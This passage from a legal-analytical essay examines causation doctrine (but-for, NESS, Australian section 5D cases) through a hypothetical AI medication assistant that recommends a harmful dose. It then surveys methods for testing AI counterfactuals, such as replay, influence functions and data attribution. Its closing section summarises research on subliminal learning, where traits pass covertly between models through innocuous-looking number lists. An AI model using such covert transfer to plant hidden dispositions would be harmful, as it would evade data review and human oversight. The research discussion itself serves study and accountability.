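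A more serious difficulty is that the results depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose an expert for the clinic adds a variable T, which is 1 only if the table alone supplied the wrong dose. That requires C to be 1 and D to be 0, so T was 0 on the day. The new equation, H = M × max(D, T), predicts an injury in the same combinations as the old one. But the test now lets us hold T at 0 while changing D to 0, which leaves the patient unharmed. The supplier's mistake becomes a cause by itself, and the clinic's is not part of any cause. An expert for the supplier could clear the supplier in the same way, by adding a variable that is 1 only if D is 1 and C is 0.

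Halpern discusses a model of this kind for a forest fire with two sources and regards the result as an advantage, because he thinks the choice of variables shows what the modeller cares about in how the fire came about. That is reasonable in a research paper, but the parties to a lawsuit care about different things. Before accepting T, a judge should ask for evidence that it describes something in the assistant, such as the order in which it consults its sources. The mathematics at least makes the disagreement visible, because each expert has to write the assumption down.

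### Burrage and the description of the harm

The result of the but-for test also depends on how people describe a case. Edelman thinks a court has to decide which event and which outcome it wants to connect before it asks about causation. He discusses Burrage v United States (2014), in which a long-time drug user named Banka died after a binge that included heroin supplied by Burrage. The criminal statute applied if the death "resulted from" the use of the drug. Experts testified that Banka might have died even without the heroin. The US Supreme Court gave the words their ordinary but-for meaning and held that the prosecution had not shown that using the heroin caused the death.

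Edelman then varies the facts so that the user has overdosed on prescription drugs before taking the heroin. On these facts, the heroin did not cause the overdose, but it did cause "the overdose that included illegal opioid drugs". The answers differ only because the outcome is described differently.

The patient's lawyers could try to show that the supplier was a cause by describing the injury in more detail. The wrong fine-tuning data was not necessary for the patient's injury, but it was necessary for an injury from a dose that appeared in two of the assistant's sources. But a detailed enough description makes almost anything necessary. For example, the choice of the assistant's typeface would be a cause of "an injury that followed an answer in that typeface". In negligence, the description should match the damage for which the patient wants compensation, and the second source of the wrong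 dose did not make the injury worse.

The time of the harm is a more defensible detail to include. Edelman observes that a shooting is more accurately described as causing the victim to die earlier than they otherwise would have. If the harm is Victoria's death at the time she died, Sharon's shot therefore passes the but-for test and the poison fails it. Specifying the time does not help with the supplier and the clinic, because either mistake alone would have led to the same dose at the same time.

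### Grouping the wrongdoers

A court could redescribe the cause instead of the harm. Correcting only D or only C does not save the patient, but correcting both does. Under an aggregate version of the but-for test, the supplier's and the clinic's mistakes were therefore necessary together, and the court could treat both organisations as causes of the injury.

It is not obvious what entitles a court to treat the two mistakes as a group, since neither organisation knew of the other's. Without some restriction, aggregation would make anything a cause. If the missing check had been corrected and the clinic's waiting room repainted, the patient would have been unharmed, but nobody would call the old paint a cause. Requiring the group to be minimal, with no factor that could be left out, excludes the paint but not the poison in Victoria's tea, because saving her would have required preventing both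 the poison and the shot. Aggregation therefore cannot by itself distinguish two factors that both contributed from a pair in which only one did. A court would have to establish separately which factors contributed, for example by using NESS.

A better reason for grouping the supplier and the clinic is that the patient was entitled to reasonable care from both. If both had taken care, the patient would not have been injured, and it seems unfair to let each rely on the other's breach. Stapleton makes a related distinction about the club vote. If three of the votes had been lawful, an unlawful vote would still be a factual cause of the member's expulsion, but it would not have caused damage, because he would have been expelled even if nobody had breached a duty to him.

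Wright and Puppe describe a similar rule, the "no worse off" limitation, which can relieve a defendant of responsibility for an injury that would almost certainly have happened anyway because of a condition nobody is responsible for. They insist that this rule concerns responsibility and that courts often confuse it with the but-for test of causation.

Suppose only the supplier was careless. Reasonable developers did not yet build in dose checks, and the clinic used the official table of the day, which later turned out to be wrong. The supplier's data would still be a cause under NESS if the assistant used it. But the patient would have received the same dose even if everyone had taken reasonable care, so the supplier has a strong argument against paying damages. Its position would be close to that of the hospital in Barnett.

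### Whether causation means necessity

Edelman would accept that unfairness can be a reason for liability, but he does not think it makes an unnecessary factor a cause. In his view, causation means necessity, so an event that made no difference to the outcome did not cause it. A court may still impose liability, as long as it admits it is doing so without causation and gives a reason. He thinks this is more transparent than widening the meaning of "cause" to cover cases in which the court wants the defendant to pay.

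Edelman finds that the law already does this quite often. Kuwait Airways sued Iraqi Airways for taking over aircraft that Iraqi forces had brought to Iraq after the 1990 invasion. Coalition bombing later destroyed the aircraft. The House of Lords awarded damages, although on Edelman's reading Kuwait Airways would have lost the aircraft even if Iraqi Airways had done nothing. A fraudster can also be liable for a lie that influenced the victim's decision, even if the victim would have decided the same way without it. Edelman suggests that the law does this in fraud cases to protect individual autonomy. The injured patient's lawyers would need a comparably strong reason in negligence, and the argument that each careless organisation could otherwise escape liability by pointing to the other may be good enough.

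Weigand, a lawyer writing about Massachusetts, defends the but-for test more strictly. He criticizes the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, for accepting as causes factors that are neither necessary nor sufficient but belong to a set that is sufficient. Weigand thinks this dilutes the connection required for legal responsibility. He suggests that courts could handle the difficult cases through rules about concerted or concurrent activity and confine any looser standard to clearly defined circumstances.

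Massachusetts's highest court adopted a compromise in Doull v Foster (2021). The jury had found that a nurse practitioner negligently failed to diagnose a patient's blood clot, but that this negligence did not cause the patient's injury or death. As Esposito explains, the majority made but-for the test for most cases, including those with several possible causes, but kept an exception for causes that are each sufficient to produce the harm, like the merging fires. The supplier and the clinic would probably fall within such an exception. The five publishers might fall outside it, because no single document was enough to teach the model the wrong dose.

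Stapleton thinks it is factually wrong to say that a factor must be necessary for an outcome to be a cause of it. The walker is dead with two bullets in him, and she considers each hunter's involvement indisputable. She argues that asking a court to decide as a matter of values whether a hunter's shot should count as a cause would present a factual question as a normative one.

Edelman uses a football match to respond to NESS. Chile beat Australia 3–1 at the 2014 World Cup, with goals from three different players. Any two of the goals would have been enough to win, so under NESS each one is a cause of the victory. Edelman would rather say that each player contributed to the win and that none of them individually caused it. If one player had scored two or three of the goals, he would say that player's scoring caused the win.

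Edelman and Stapleton agree that each goal or bullet contributed, so their dispute looks partly verbal, but the choice of words affects who has to justify what. If contribution is causation, the patient can prove causation by showing that the supplier's data helped to produce the answer, and the supplier then needs a reason to limit its liability. If causation requires necessity, the patient has failed to prove an element of the claim and has to persuade the court to make an exception, which a cautious judge might well refuse to do.

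Both sides want courts to separate causation from the question of how far responsibility should extend. A study of American jury instructions, cited by Wright, gives them some practical support. Almost a quarter of the people interviewed misunderstood "proximate cause", the traditional phrase that combines the two. Some thought it meant an approximate or estimated cause.

Stapleton and Wright seem to have the better account of a case where two wrong doses both fed into the assistant's answer. An engineer's report on the incident would be incomplete if it left out the supplier's data because the table contained the same error. It is less clear that their approach works when there are thousands of contributors.

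### One document among millions

Suppose the wrong dose came from the base model's original training data instead of the fine-tuning. The data contains many millions of documents, and 50,000 of them give the wrong dose. Any 1,000 of those 50,000 would have been enough for the model to learn it. (These numbers are invented, and real models do not have such a sharp threshold.) One of the 50,000 is a web page that a student wrote years ago and forgot.

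The student's page fails the but-for test easily, because the other 49,999 documents would have taught the model the same thing. Under NESS it is a cause. The page and 999 of the others are enough to teach the model the wrong dose, which together with the missing check is enough to injure the patient, and without the page that set falls one document short. Each of the other 49,999 documents is a cause for the same reason. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, someone would have to remove 49,001 documents to prevent the harm, so the page is part of a great many joint causes of that size. (Halpern and others have also proposed numerical degrees of responsibility, which could reflect how little one page matters.)

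Supporters of NESS can accept this result. On their view, a tiny contribution is still a contribution, as one vote is in a large election, and the student avoids liability for other reasons. The student probably owed the patient no duty of care, and a court could also find the injury outside the scope of the student's liability. This is a fair reply, but it means that the causal test barely narrows the list of possible defendants.

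The phrase "contributes in any way" could cover even more causes. Training on any document slightly changes the numbers inside a model, so a court that read the phrase literally might count a page about gardening as a contributor to every answer about drugs. NESS is more restrictive, because the gardening page would have to complete a set of conditions sufficient to produce the wrong dose. But if the page pushed the model very slightly towards that dose, it could in principle complete a set that was otherwise just short of sufficient.

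The but-for test has the opposite problem. Under it, the student's page did not cause the model to learn the wrong dose, which is sensible, but neither did any other document. Part of the solution is to apply the test to each defendant's wrongful conduct as a whole rather than to each document. If one publisher had carelessly supplied 49,500 of the 50,000 documents, only 500 would remain without them, too few to teach the model the dose. The publisher's carelessness would therefore be a but-for cause, even though no single document would be.

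Halpern considers two companies that dump pollutant into a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms and company B dumps 60, and 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Company A's dumping is necessary, because 60 kilograms would not have killed them. Company B's is neither necessary nor sufficient. Halpern's modified definition of causation makes only A a cause. Under earlier versions of the definition, B is also a cause if A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms, but not if A's only options were 100 kilograms or nothing. Halpern thinks the law would typically count B as a contributing cause, and doubts whether that should depend on what A might have dumped.

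NESS has a similar difficulty. If A's 100 kilograms count as a single fact, B is not necessary to any sufficient set. If a court may count only 50 of A's kilograms, those 50 and B's 60 form a sufficient set to which B is necessary. The same would be true of two publishers who supplied 100 and 60 wrong documents to a model that needed 80. The court would have to decide how finely to divide the facts, and the definition of NESS contains no rule for doing so.

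Edelman's demand for a separate justification is therefore more attractive for training data than for the supplier and the clinic. A finding that two careless organisations each contributed to an injury identifies who was involved, but a court that finds that each of 50,000 documents contributed has made little progress in deciding who should answer for it.

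## What Australian law now requires

In most of Australia, a patient suing for negligence over the medication assistant would now have to satisfy a statute before relying on March v Stramare. Parliaments began passing these statutes in 2002. They require courts to decide separately whether the wrong made a difference to the harm and whether the wrongdoer ought to pay for it. Mason had answered both questions together, as a matter of common sense.

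### The Ipp Report and section 5D

By 2002 public liability insurance had become so expensive that Australian governments asked a panel chaired by Justice David Ipp to review the law of negligence. The panel's final report, the Ipp Report, came out in October. The next month ministers agreed to carry out its main recommendations but not its proposal for one national statute, so each state passed its own. New South Wales, whose bill the ministers had chosen as a model, put the new rules on causation in section 5D of its Civil Liability Act. AustLII's *Civil Liability Act 2002* (2002), a free online copy of the statute, has the full wording.

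Under section 5D(1), a court can find that negligence caused harm only if the negligence was "a necessary condition of the occurrence of the harm" and it is appropriate for the negligent person's liability to extend to that harm. The Act calls the first requirement factual causation and the second scope of liability. Courts address policy under scope of liability, where they must consider whether the defendant should be responsible, and why. The High Court of Australia noted in Strong v Woolworths that the panel had credited this division to Stapleton.

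Section 5D(2) allows a court, in "an exceptional case", to accept negligence as a factual cause even though the claimant cannot establish that it was a necessary condition. The court must act "in accordance with established principles" and must again consider whether and why the defendant should be responsible.

Under section 5D(3), if the case depends on what the injured person would have done had the defendant taken care, the court disregards anything that person has said about it since the injury, unless the statement goes against their own interest. A patient therefore cannot help the claim by testifying that a warning about the assistant would have made them refuse the drug. The rule covers only the person who suffered the harm, so the nurse could still testify about how a warning would have changed the treatment.

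Section 5D deals with most of Mason's reasons for rejecting an exclusive but-for test. In both the speeding taxi and the steep staircase examples, the earlier wrong was necessary for the result, so the court only has to decide whether the wrongdoer should answer for it, which is now a question of scope. Cases with multiple sufficient causes are harder to fit within the section. The Ipp panel saw that they did not fit a but-for test, but it made no recommendation because lawyers generally thought the common law's rules for them were satisfactory and fair. Parliament then enacted a test of necessity that does not mention those rules.

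### Differences between the states

The High Court has said that every other state and the Australian Capital Territory have substantially replicated section 5D. The Northern Territory has no equivalent, so the common law of March still applies there.

The main differences are in the exception. New South Wales allows it in "an exceptional case", while Victoria and Western Australia allow it in "an appropriate case", which may make judges there a little readier to use the exception. In Western Australia, the court must also consider whether and why the loss should stay with the person who suffered it.

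South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory have a narrower exception. It applies when several defendants negligently exposed a person to a similar risk and the court cannot assign responsibility for the harm to any one or more of them. It suits claims where nobody can tell whose asbestos caused a disease. It fits the medication assistant case awkwardly, because the court knows what each organisation did and how the mistakes combined. A patient suing the supplier or the clinic in South Australia, where March's accident happened, might now find the statute less helpful than in New South Wales.

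### Adeels Palace

The High Court first applied section 5D in *Adeels Palace Pty Ltd v Anthony Moubarak* (2009), a case about a shooting at a Sydney restaurant. According to the court's summary, a fight broke out on the dance floor in the early hours of New Year's Day 2003, and a man was hit in the face. He left, came back with a gun and shot two people, first a man who had done nothing to him and then the man who had hit him. Both victims sued the restaurant for having no security guards at the door. They won in the lower courts but lost in the High Court.

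The High Court of Australia held that where the Act applies, courts must apply its words, not Mason's approach. The judges did not decide whether the two would ever lead to different answers. They equated factual causation with the but-for test and found that the injured men had not satisfied it. Guards might have turned away a drunk who wanted to throw a punch, but no evidence showed that they would have stopped an armed man set on revenge. The men's own security expert said only that a guard would have altered the chain of events and so probably the outcome.

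The injured men also argued that violence between guests was exactly the kind of harm the restaurant had a duty to prevent. The court answered that this might matter to the scope of liability but could not replace proof of factual causation. Mason had made a similar argument about the parked truck, but the parking was plainly necessary for that collision. After Adeels Palace, a claimant has to prove that the negligence was necessary for the harm before that kind of argument can help.

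Finally, the men argued that theirs was an exceptional case under section 5D(2). The court noted that the Act does not define "exceptional case", so the scope of the phrase depends on how far established principles allow a departure from the but-for test. No established principle made a restaurant liable for a deliberate shooting merely because guards might have prevented it.

### Strong v Woolworths and the sufficient set

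Kathryn Strong, who had lost a leg above the knee, was walking on crutches outside a Big W store at about 12:30 pm one day in 2004 when a crutch slipped on a greasy chip. The fall seriously injured her spine. Woolworths, which ran the store, had no system for inspecting that area. A trial judge awarded her about $580,000, but the Court of Appeal set the award aside because nobody knew when the chip had fallen, and even a good system might have missed one dropped a few minutes before she slipped.

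Four High Court judges, forming a majority, restored the award. Reasonable care required an inspection at least every 20 minutes, and nobody had inspected the area since about eight o'clock. An adequate system would have removed any chip dropped in the 250 minutes between then and ten past twelve. In the 20 minutes after that, an inspection might have come too early to find it. If the chip was equally likely to fall at any minute, there was about a 93 per cent chance that it fell in the longer period. The judges gave no figure, but they held that the probabilities favoured Ms Strong and that this was enough.

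The majority's explanation of the statute matters more for the medication assistant. Ms Strong's lawyers had complained that the Court of Appeal required the negligence to be the only necessary condition of the harm. The majority thought the lawyers had misread the Court of Appeal. They explained that a harm can have more than one set of conditions, and that negligence satisfies section 5D(1)(a) if it is needed to complete a set that is "jointly sufficient" for the harm.

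Read alone, that passage looks like the NESS test, under which the wrong fine-tuning data (D) and the clinic's outdated table (C) each complete a sufficient set with the missing check (M). On this reading, both D and C are necessary conditions under the Act. The footnotes give this reading some support, because the judges cited Hart and Honoré for the passage and Wright's 1985 article shortly before it.

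The rest of the judgment makes the wide reading hard to accept. The majority had just called section 5D(1)(a) a statutory statement of the but-for test, and had given harms with more than one sufficient condition as examples of where that test produces anomalous results. A few pages later they declined to decide how section 5D accommodates such harms. If the passage about sets had already covered D and C, there would have been little left to decide. The majority probably meant only that negligence can be one of several conditions that were all needed for the harm. They repeated a New South Wales judge's example, in which one driver goes through a red light and hits another who is not paying attention.

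The majority also explained why the phrase "material contribution" is confusing. Some judges use it for a condition that was necessary but not the only one, such as either driver's carelessness in that collision, while others use it for a contribution that nobody can show was necessary. In Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956), a worker developed a lung disease after breathing silica dust from several machines. His employer was at fault only for the dust from the swing grinders, and most of the dust had come from pneumatic hammers. The House of Lords still held the employer liable because the grinders had added more than a negligible amount. In New South Wales, a contribution that a claimant cannot show was necessary can count as a cause only through the exception in section 5D(2).

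### Wallace v Kam

A year later, in *Wallace v Kam* (2013), the High Court of Australia described factual causation in stricter terms. A surgeon had not warned his patient, Mr Wallace, that a back operation could temporarily damage nerves in his thighs and carried a one-in-twenty chance of permanent paralysis. Only the nerve damage occurred. Mr Wallace would have accepted that risk if he had known of it, but the court assumed that a warning about paralysis would have made him refuse the operation. On that assumption, the failure to warn was a factual cause of the nerve damage, but he lost on scope of liability.

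The five judges wrote that factual causation involves "nothing more or less than the application of a 'but for' test", so the answer does not depend on the court's values. They also doubted that common sense would usually help much with scope, unless a judge could explain the experience behind it. This leaves little room for Mason's approach in negligence cases under the Act.

The supplier and the clinic both escape liability under that definition, which is consistent with Strong if the passage about sufficient sets is given its narrower reading. Chief Justice French and Justice Crennan joined both judgments, and the court in Wallace supported its but-for definition by citing the paragraph of Strong that equates the statute with that test. The patient's lawyers could reply that Wallace did not involve multiple sufficient causes either, so the court had no reason to consider the wider reading.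 That is a fair point, but a trial judge would probably still hold that D and C were not necessary conditions.

### The exceptional case

The patient would then have to rely on section 5D(2). In Strong, the High Court accepted that at common law each sufficient condition may count as an independent cause of the injury. It cited, among other authorities, a page of McHugh's judgment in March, so McHugh seems to have left room for this exception even though he wanted the but-for test to govern causation. The exception looks like an established principle of the kind the Act requires.

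The supplier could answer that section 5D(2) has a different purpose. The Ipp panel had proposed special treatment for cases with an "evidentiary gap", where science cannot show whether a wrong was necessary. The worked example has no such gap, because the facts show that neither D nor C was necessary.

The words of the subsection seem wide enough to cover both situations, because negligence that was plainly unnecessary to the harm also "cannot be established" as necessary. The supplier's interpretation would also mean that Parliament had abolished rules without mentioning them, even though the panel had left them alone because lawyers thought them fair. Section 5D(2) probably preserves those rules, but the High Court has not decided the point. Even if it agreed, the patient would have to give the court a good reason to hold each defendant responsible.

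### Lewis and the 82 days

Steven Lewis was serving a 12-month sentence on weekends for smashing a glass into someone's face. After he missed several weekends and failed an alcohol test, a board cancelled the weekend arrangement, and he spent 82 days in full-time prison. The board's decision was invalid because it had not given him a fair hearing, and he sued for false imprisonment. *Lewis v Australian Capital Territory* (2020) reached the High Court of Australia, where all five judges who heard the case held that he was entitled only to nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a breach of a legal right. The board had a statutory duty to cancel the arrangement, so he would have spent the same 82 days in prison even after a fair hearing.

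Mr Lewis's claim was for false imprisonment, not negligence, and section 5D's local equivalent did not apply. False imprisonment is wrongful even if it causes no loss, so the counterfactual mattered only to compensation. But the judges' account of how to construct a counterfactual is useful more generally. Mr Lewis wanted the court to imagine that he had not gone to prison. Edelman, by then a High Court judge, replied that this assumed the answer, because a court may remove only the wrongful act from the facts. Likewise, the patient could not ask the court to imagine that the assistant had recommended no dose.

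Mr Lewis also relied on the cases about merging fires to argue that he did not have to show that his imprisonment was necessary for his loss. Edelman treated those cases as exceptional and said that liability for a loss that would lawfully have happened anyway requires an exceptional justification.

Justice Edelman asked whether the same loss would have occurred lawfully without the defendant's wrong. Mr Lewis would have been lawfully imprisoned for the same 82 days. If the supplier's data had been correct, the patient would still have been injured, but only through the negligence of the clinic and the developer, so the word "lawfully" may help the patient's claim against the supplier. Justice Gageler similarly thought the law "would be an ass" if a prisoner lost compensation because other unlawful conduct would have led to his imprisonment anyway.

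Resting the whole claim on this argument would be risky. Gageler tied his reasoning to the law's protection of liberty, and Edelman still called the merging fires exceptional, which suggests he did not think the word "lawfully" resolved that case. The word is also absent from section 5D(1)(a). The argument would probably work better as a reason for using section 5D(2), since neither organisation should benefit from the other's failure.

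In March 2026, the High Court of Australia declined to clarify how the "but for" and "material contribution" tests differ. In *Porter v Mulcahy & Co Accounting Services Pty Ltd* (2026), seven judges refused permission to appeal from a Victorian decision. They saw too little reason to doubt the result and called the case an "unsuitable vehicle" for deciding the question. Such a refusal sets no precedent, so it left lower courts to work from *Strong* and *Wallace*.

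### Claims outside section 5D

Section 5D applies to any claim for harm resulting from a failure to take reasonable care, whether the claimant relies on negligence, a contract or another statute. If the patient sued the clinic for careless treatment under a contract, the same causal test would apply.

The law treats claims that do not depend on carelessness differently. The most relevant of these arise under the Australian Consumer Law, which is part of the federal Competition and Consumer Act 2010 and replaced most of the consumer rules in the Trade Practices Act 1974.

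| Claim | Possible defendants | Causal link |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to take reasonable care | Developer, supplier, clinic | The failure was a necessary condition of the harm, or the case is exceptional; the harm must also be within scope |
| Misleading conduct | Any business that misled someone | The claimant suffered loss "because of" the conduct |
| Goods with a safety defect | The manufacturer | The person suffered injury "because of" the defect |

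The common-sense approach has lasted best in cases of misleading conduct. Under the 1974 Act, a person could recover loss suffered "by" such conduct. In 1992 the High Court read "by" as adopting the practical or common-sense idea of causation from March, except where the Act modified it. Some judges later became more cautious. According to Hearsay's summary, Stapleton called common sense an empty slogan in this setting too, though she accepted that the Act's purposes might justify different limits on liability for different breaches. Edelman suggested in 2015 that the common-sense test might be in decline.

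This claim would not help the patient much anyway, because the federal Act generally bars damages for personal injury caused by misleading conduct, apart from injuries connected with tobacco. The clinic, however, might recover its own financial losses if the supplier had advertised that the assistant checked every dose against a safe maximum and the clinic bought it for that reason.

The rules on defective goods do cover personal injury. A manufacturer is liable if its goods are less safe than people are generally entitled to expect and someone suffers an injury because of that defect. The injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and need not have bought the goods. The statutory definition of goods includes computer software, but a court might decide that a model a clinic uses over the internet is a service. The phrase "because of" does not expressly require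 the defect to have been necessary for the injury, and courts might interpret it in light of the common law, as they did with "by".

The Adeels Palace plaintiffs also brought a consumer claim for breach of a warranty that the 1974 Act implied into contracts for services. The High Court said they had to show at least that the breach had materially contributed to their injuries, and the claim failed because they had not shown this. The Court left open whether they would have needed to show more.

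### The patient's claims against each organisation

The negligence claim against the developer is the strongest on causation. A dose check would have prevented the patient's harm, so M satisfies section 5D(1)(a) on any reading of Strong and Wallace. The parties would dispute duty and scope. If the patient also sued over defective goods, the developer might argue that the base model was only a component and that the defect came entirely from the design of the finished assistant, which is a defence under the Australian Consumer Law.

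A claim against the supplier based only on the wrong fine-tuning data would depend on section 5D(2). The patient's lawyers could avoid that difficulty by arguing instead that a reasonable supplier would not have released a medical assistant without a dose check, whatever the developer had done. If the court agreed, the missing check would be a but-for cause, because a check would have caught the wrong dose from either source. A claim over defective goods could work similarly. The supplier sold the fine-tuned model as a whole, so if the court treated the supplier as the manufacturer, the missing check would be a defect in its own product even though the developer had made the mistake.

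The clinic has the most direct relationship with the patient and would find it hard to deny a duty of care. But it is probably not a manufacturer, and its outdated table raises the same problem as the supplier's data. The patient could instead allege that the clinic was careless to use the assistant without a pharmacist reviewing the doses. That omission would be a necessary condition of the harm if a pharmacist would probably have noticed the dangerous dose and stopped it. The patient would need evidence of this. The men shot at Adeels Palace lost because they had no comparable evidence about the guards.

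## Testing what an AI system would have done otherwise

In Barnett, the judge could only imagine how the morning would have gone if a doctor had examined the watchman. With software, an expert who has the right records can sometimes test what would have happened, for example by correcting the supplier's data or replacing the clinic's table and checking whether the medication assistant still recommends the dangerous dose. Replaying one conversation may cost a few cents, while retraining a large base model can cost many millions of dollars.

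### Replaying the conversation

The easiest test is to rerun the logged conversation with one of the deployer's choices changed. To test the effect of the clinic's table, an expert would replace it with the current one, keep the nurse's question, the standing instructions and the model the same, and read the new answer. The expert could test a different instruction in the same way, or a rule that blocks any dose above a safe maximum.

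The log would show an outdated table in the prompt and the same dose in the answer, but that match does not prove that the table made any difference. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, criticise the common practice of having a person or a language model read the record of a failed run and name the cause. They argue that a reader cannot tell a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. To tell them apart, someone has to change the suspected factor and let the system continue.

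The replay also has to start from the right place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, with a fixed program doing the work of the language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot agreed with one another in all 24 situations. But they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had left out the software's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that as well, all 24 matched. (The differences never changed the final result in this experiment, but nobody should count on that with a dose.)

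Several replays of a conversation can agree with each other and still all differ from what actually happened. An expert should first replay the conversation with nothing changed and report how often the model gives the original answer. An exact match may be impossible when another company hosts the model, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp found with the one hosted service they tried.

### Changing the model

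To test whether the supplier's or the developer's mistake made a difference, an expert has to change the model. The easy way is to run the conversation on another version, such as the base model before the supplier fine-tuned it, or a later release with the right dose in its data. But versions usually differ in many ways, so if the later release gives a safe dose, the reason may be the corrected data, new safety training or a change nobody thought relevant. In Lewis, Edelman insisted that a court may remove only the wrongful act from the facts, and swapping versions usually changes much more than that.

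Retraining comes closer to answering the legal question. The supplier would start from the same base model, correct the wrong dose in the fine-tuning data, change nothing else and train again. Fine-tuning on a small dataset may take only hours. If the wrong dose came from the base model's original data, the developer might have to repeat months of training on thousands of specialised chips. A court is unlikely to order that for one injured patient.

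Training is also partly random because the software usually shuffles the examples, so two models trained on identical data can answer differently. A careful expert would therefore train several models with the error and several without it.

### Estimating the effect of retraining

Data attribution methods estimate how a model's output would change if particular training data were removed, usually without retraining the model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, the best-known of these methods, from statistics into machine learning.

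Training looks for the parameters (the numbers inside the model) that make the average error on n training examples as small as possible. If one example, z, counted for slightly less, the best parameters would shift slightly, and calculus gives the size and direction of the shift. Extending that small shift to the complete removal of z gives an estimate:

change in f ≈ (1/n) × ∇f · Q⁻¹∇L(z)

f is the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the dangerous dose, and ∇f describes how f responds to small changes in the parameters. L(z) is the model's error on the example, and ∇L(z) is the direction in which that error grows fastest. Q describes how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. If the result is negative, removing z would make the dangerous dose less likely.

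A court would usually want to know what would have happened if the supplier had corrected the document rather than deleted it. To estimate this, the expert replaces ∇L(z) in the formula with ∇L(z) − ∇L(z′), where z′ is the corrected document.

The mathematics works well for simple models with a single best setting of the parameters. Large neural networks have no such setting, and Q would have billions of rows and columns, so researchers have to approximate it. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae and colleagues (2022) found that for neural networks the formula often matches the results of retraining poorly. It better matches how the finished model would change if someone adjusted it to forget the example while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to where they were. An expert using the formula could therefore give a precise estimate of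 the effect of forgetting the example when the court needs to know what would have happened if the model had never been trained on it.

Some later methods follow the training process instead. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up the effect of z each time the model learned from it:

contribution of z to f ≈ −Σ η × ∇f · ∇L(z)

The sum runs over saved stages of the training, and η is the size of the training step at each stage. The sum measures how far z pushed the model towards the output during the training that actually took place. This is closer to Stapleton's idea of contribution than to necessity, because a document can push the model towards the wrong dose even if the model would have learned the same thing from other documents.

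Ilyas and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, went back to retraining, but on a large scale. They trained many models on random subsets of the data and fitted a weight to each example:

f(S) ≈ b + the sum of the weights of the examples in S

S is the subset used for training and b is a constant. Estimating the weights this way takes too much compute for a large language model. TRAK, a later method, approximates them from a small number of trained models.

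Researchers usually judge these methods by removing random parts of the data, retraining, and comparing the predicted order of the results with the real one. A score of 1 means the order was right, and 0 means the predictions were useless. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) reported that for large neural networks, existing methods' estimates often correlate only weakly with the truth. Their own method scored close to 1 by working backwards through the whole training run, which requires a full record of that run and a separate calculation for each output. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao and colleagues (2025) compared methods on language models and found that none was best at every task.

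Even a method with a high score could give a court the wrong answer, because most of these methods estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing each member. In the invented case of the 50,000 documents with the wrong dose, removing any one of them changes nothing, so an accurate estimate for each is zero. The estimate for the whole group is then also zero, although removing all 50,000 would have prevented the injury.

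### Factors that duplicate or interact

Tests that actually run the counterfactual have the same problem. The medication assistant has three mistakes, and each can be present or corrected, which gives eight versions to run. An expert who corrects one mistake at a time runs only the original and three others, and never corrects the supplier's data (D) and the clinic's table (C) together. The expert would identify only the developer's missing check (M) as a cause, as the but-for test does.

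Percentages can mislead too. If the clinic's table is gone, correcting the supplier's data prevents the injury, but so does adding the missing check, and testing one mistake at a time would credit each of the two with 100 per cent of the harm. (Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a factor's effect over every combination of the others.)

In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of corrections that turn a failure into a success. For the medication assistant, these sets are {M} and {D, C}. The researchers simulated 90 workflows in which four AI agents passed messages to each other. In a third of them, two messages had to be corrected together, and replaying one correction at a time solved none of these. Their method, which also tries pairs of corrections, found the right sets in all 90 cases with about 25 replays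 per case, compared with 56 for trying every correction alone and every pair.

These were small tests, and the experimenters supplied the corrected messages. The method also relies on a map of which messages could affect which others. When Li and colleagues hid 10 per cent of the links in that map, the score for recovering the right sets fell from 1.000 to 0.552. Incomplete logs could reduce accuracy in a similar way in a real investigation. Testing pairs is not always enough, and twenty possible factors make more than a million combinations. An expert therefore has to decide which to run, and the other side can always ask about one the expert left out.

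### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Sometimes training data look harmless and have an effect only in combination with a particular model. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the properly formatted lists, then trained a "student" model on 10,000 of them without showing it the instruction. When the animal was the owl and both models came from GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60 per cent of answers, up from about 12 per cent before training. The preference generally did not pass to students with a different base model from the teacher's.

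Suppose the supplier had fine-tuned the medication assistant on text generated by another model that tended to overstate doses, though the text never mentioned a drug. If the tendency passed only into this developer's base model, changing either the data or the base model would have prevented the injury, so the but-for test works well here. Proving either cause would be difficult in practice, because an expert would find no wrong doses in the data and nothing wrong with the base model when testing it alone. The developer would also not be careless merely because its base model reacts to the supplier's data.

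Later work has qualified the finding about shared bases. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between models with different starting parameters, training data or architecture. In most of their tests with number lists, however, this transfer was far weaker than when teacher and student were the same model. With the same model, 97 per cent of training runs produced a stronger preference than any comparison model showed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. When the starting parameters and the order of the training data both differed, only 19 per cent of runs did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Most of these experiments tested preferences for animals in very small models. When students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities instead of its lists, pairs from the same model had no consistent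 advantage.

The deployer's prompt can matter too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Each training example began with the same short, standard instruction. Under one training setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when that instruction was present at testing, and in 12.9 per cent without any instruction, close to the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues think the effect depends on a training shortcut that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, because it disappeared when they updated the whole model. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they produced the effect while updating every parameter of a small model.

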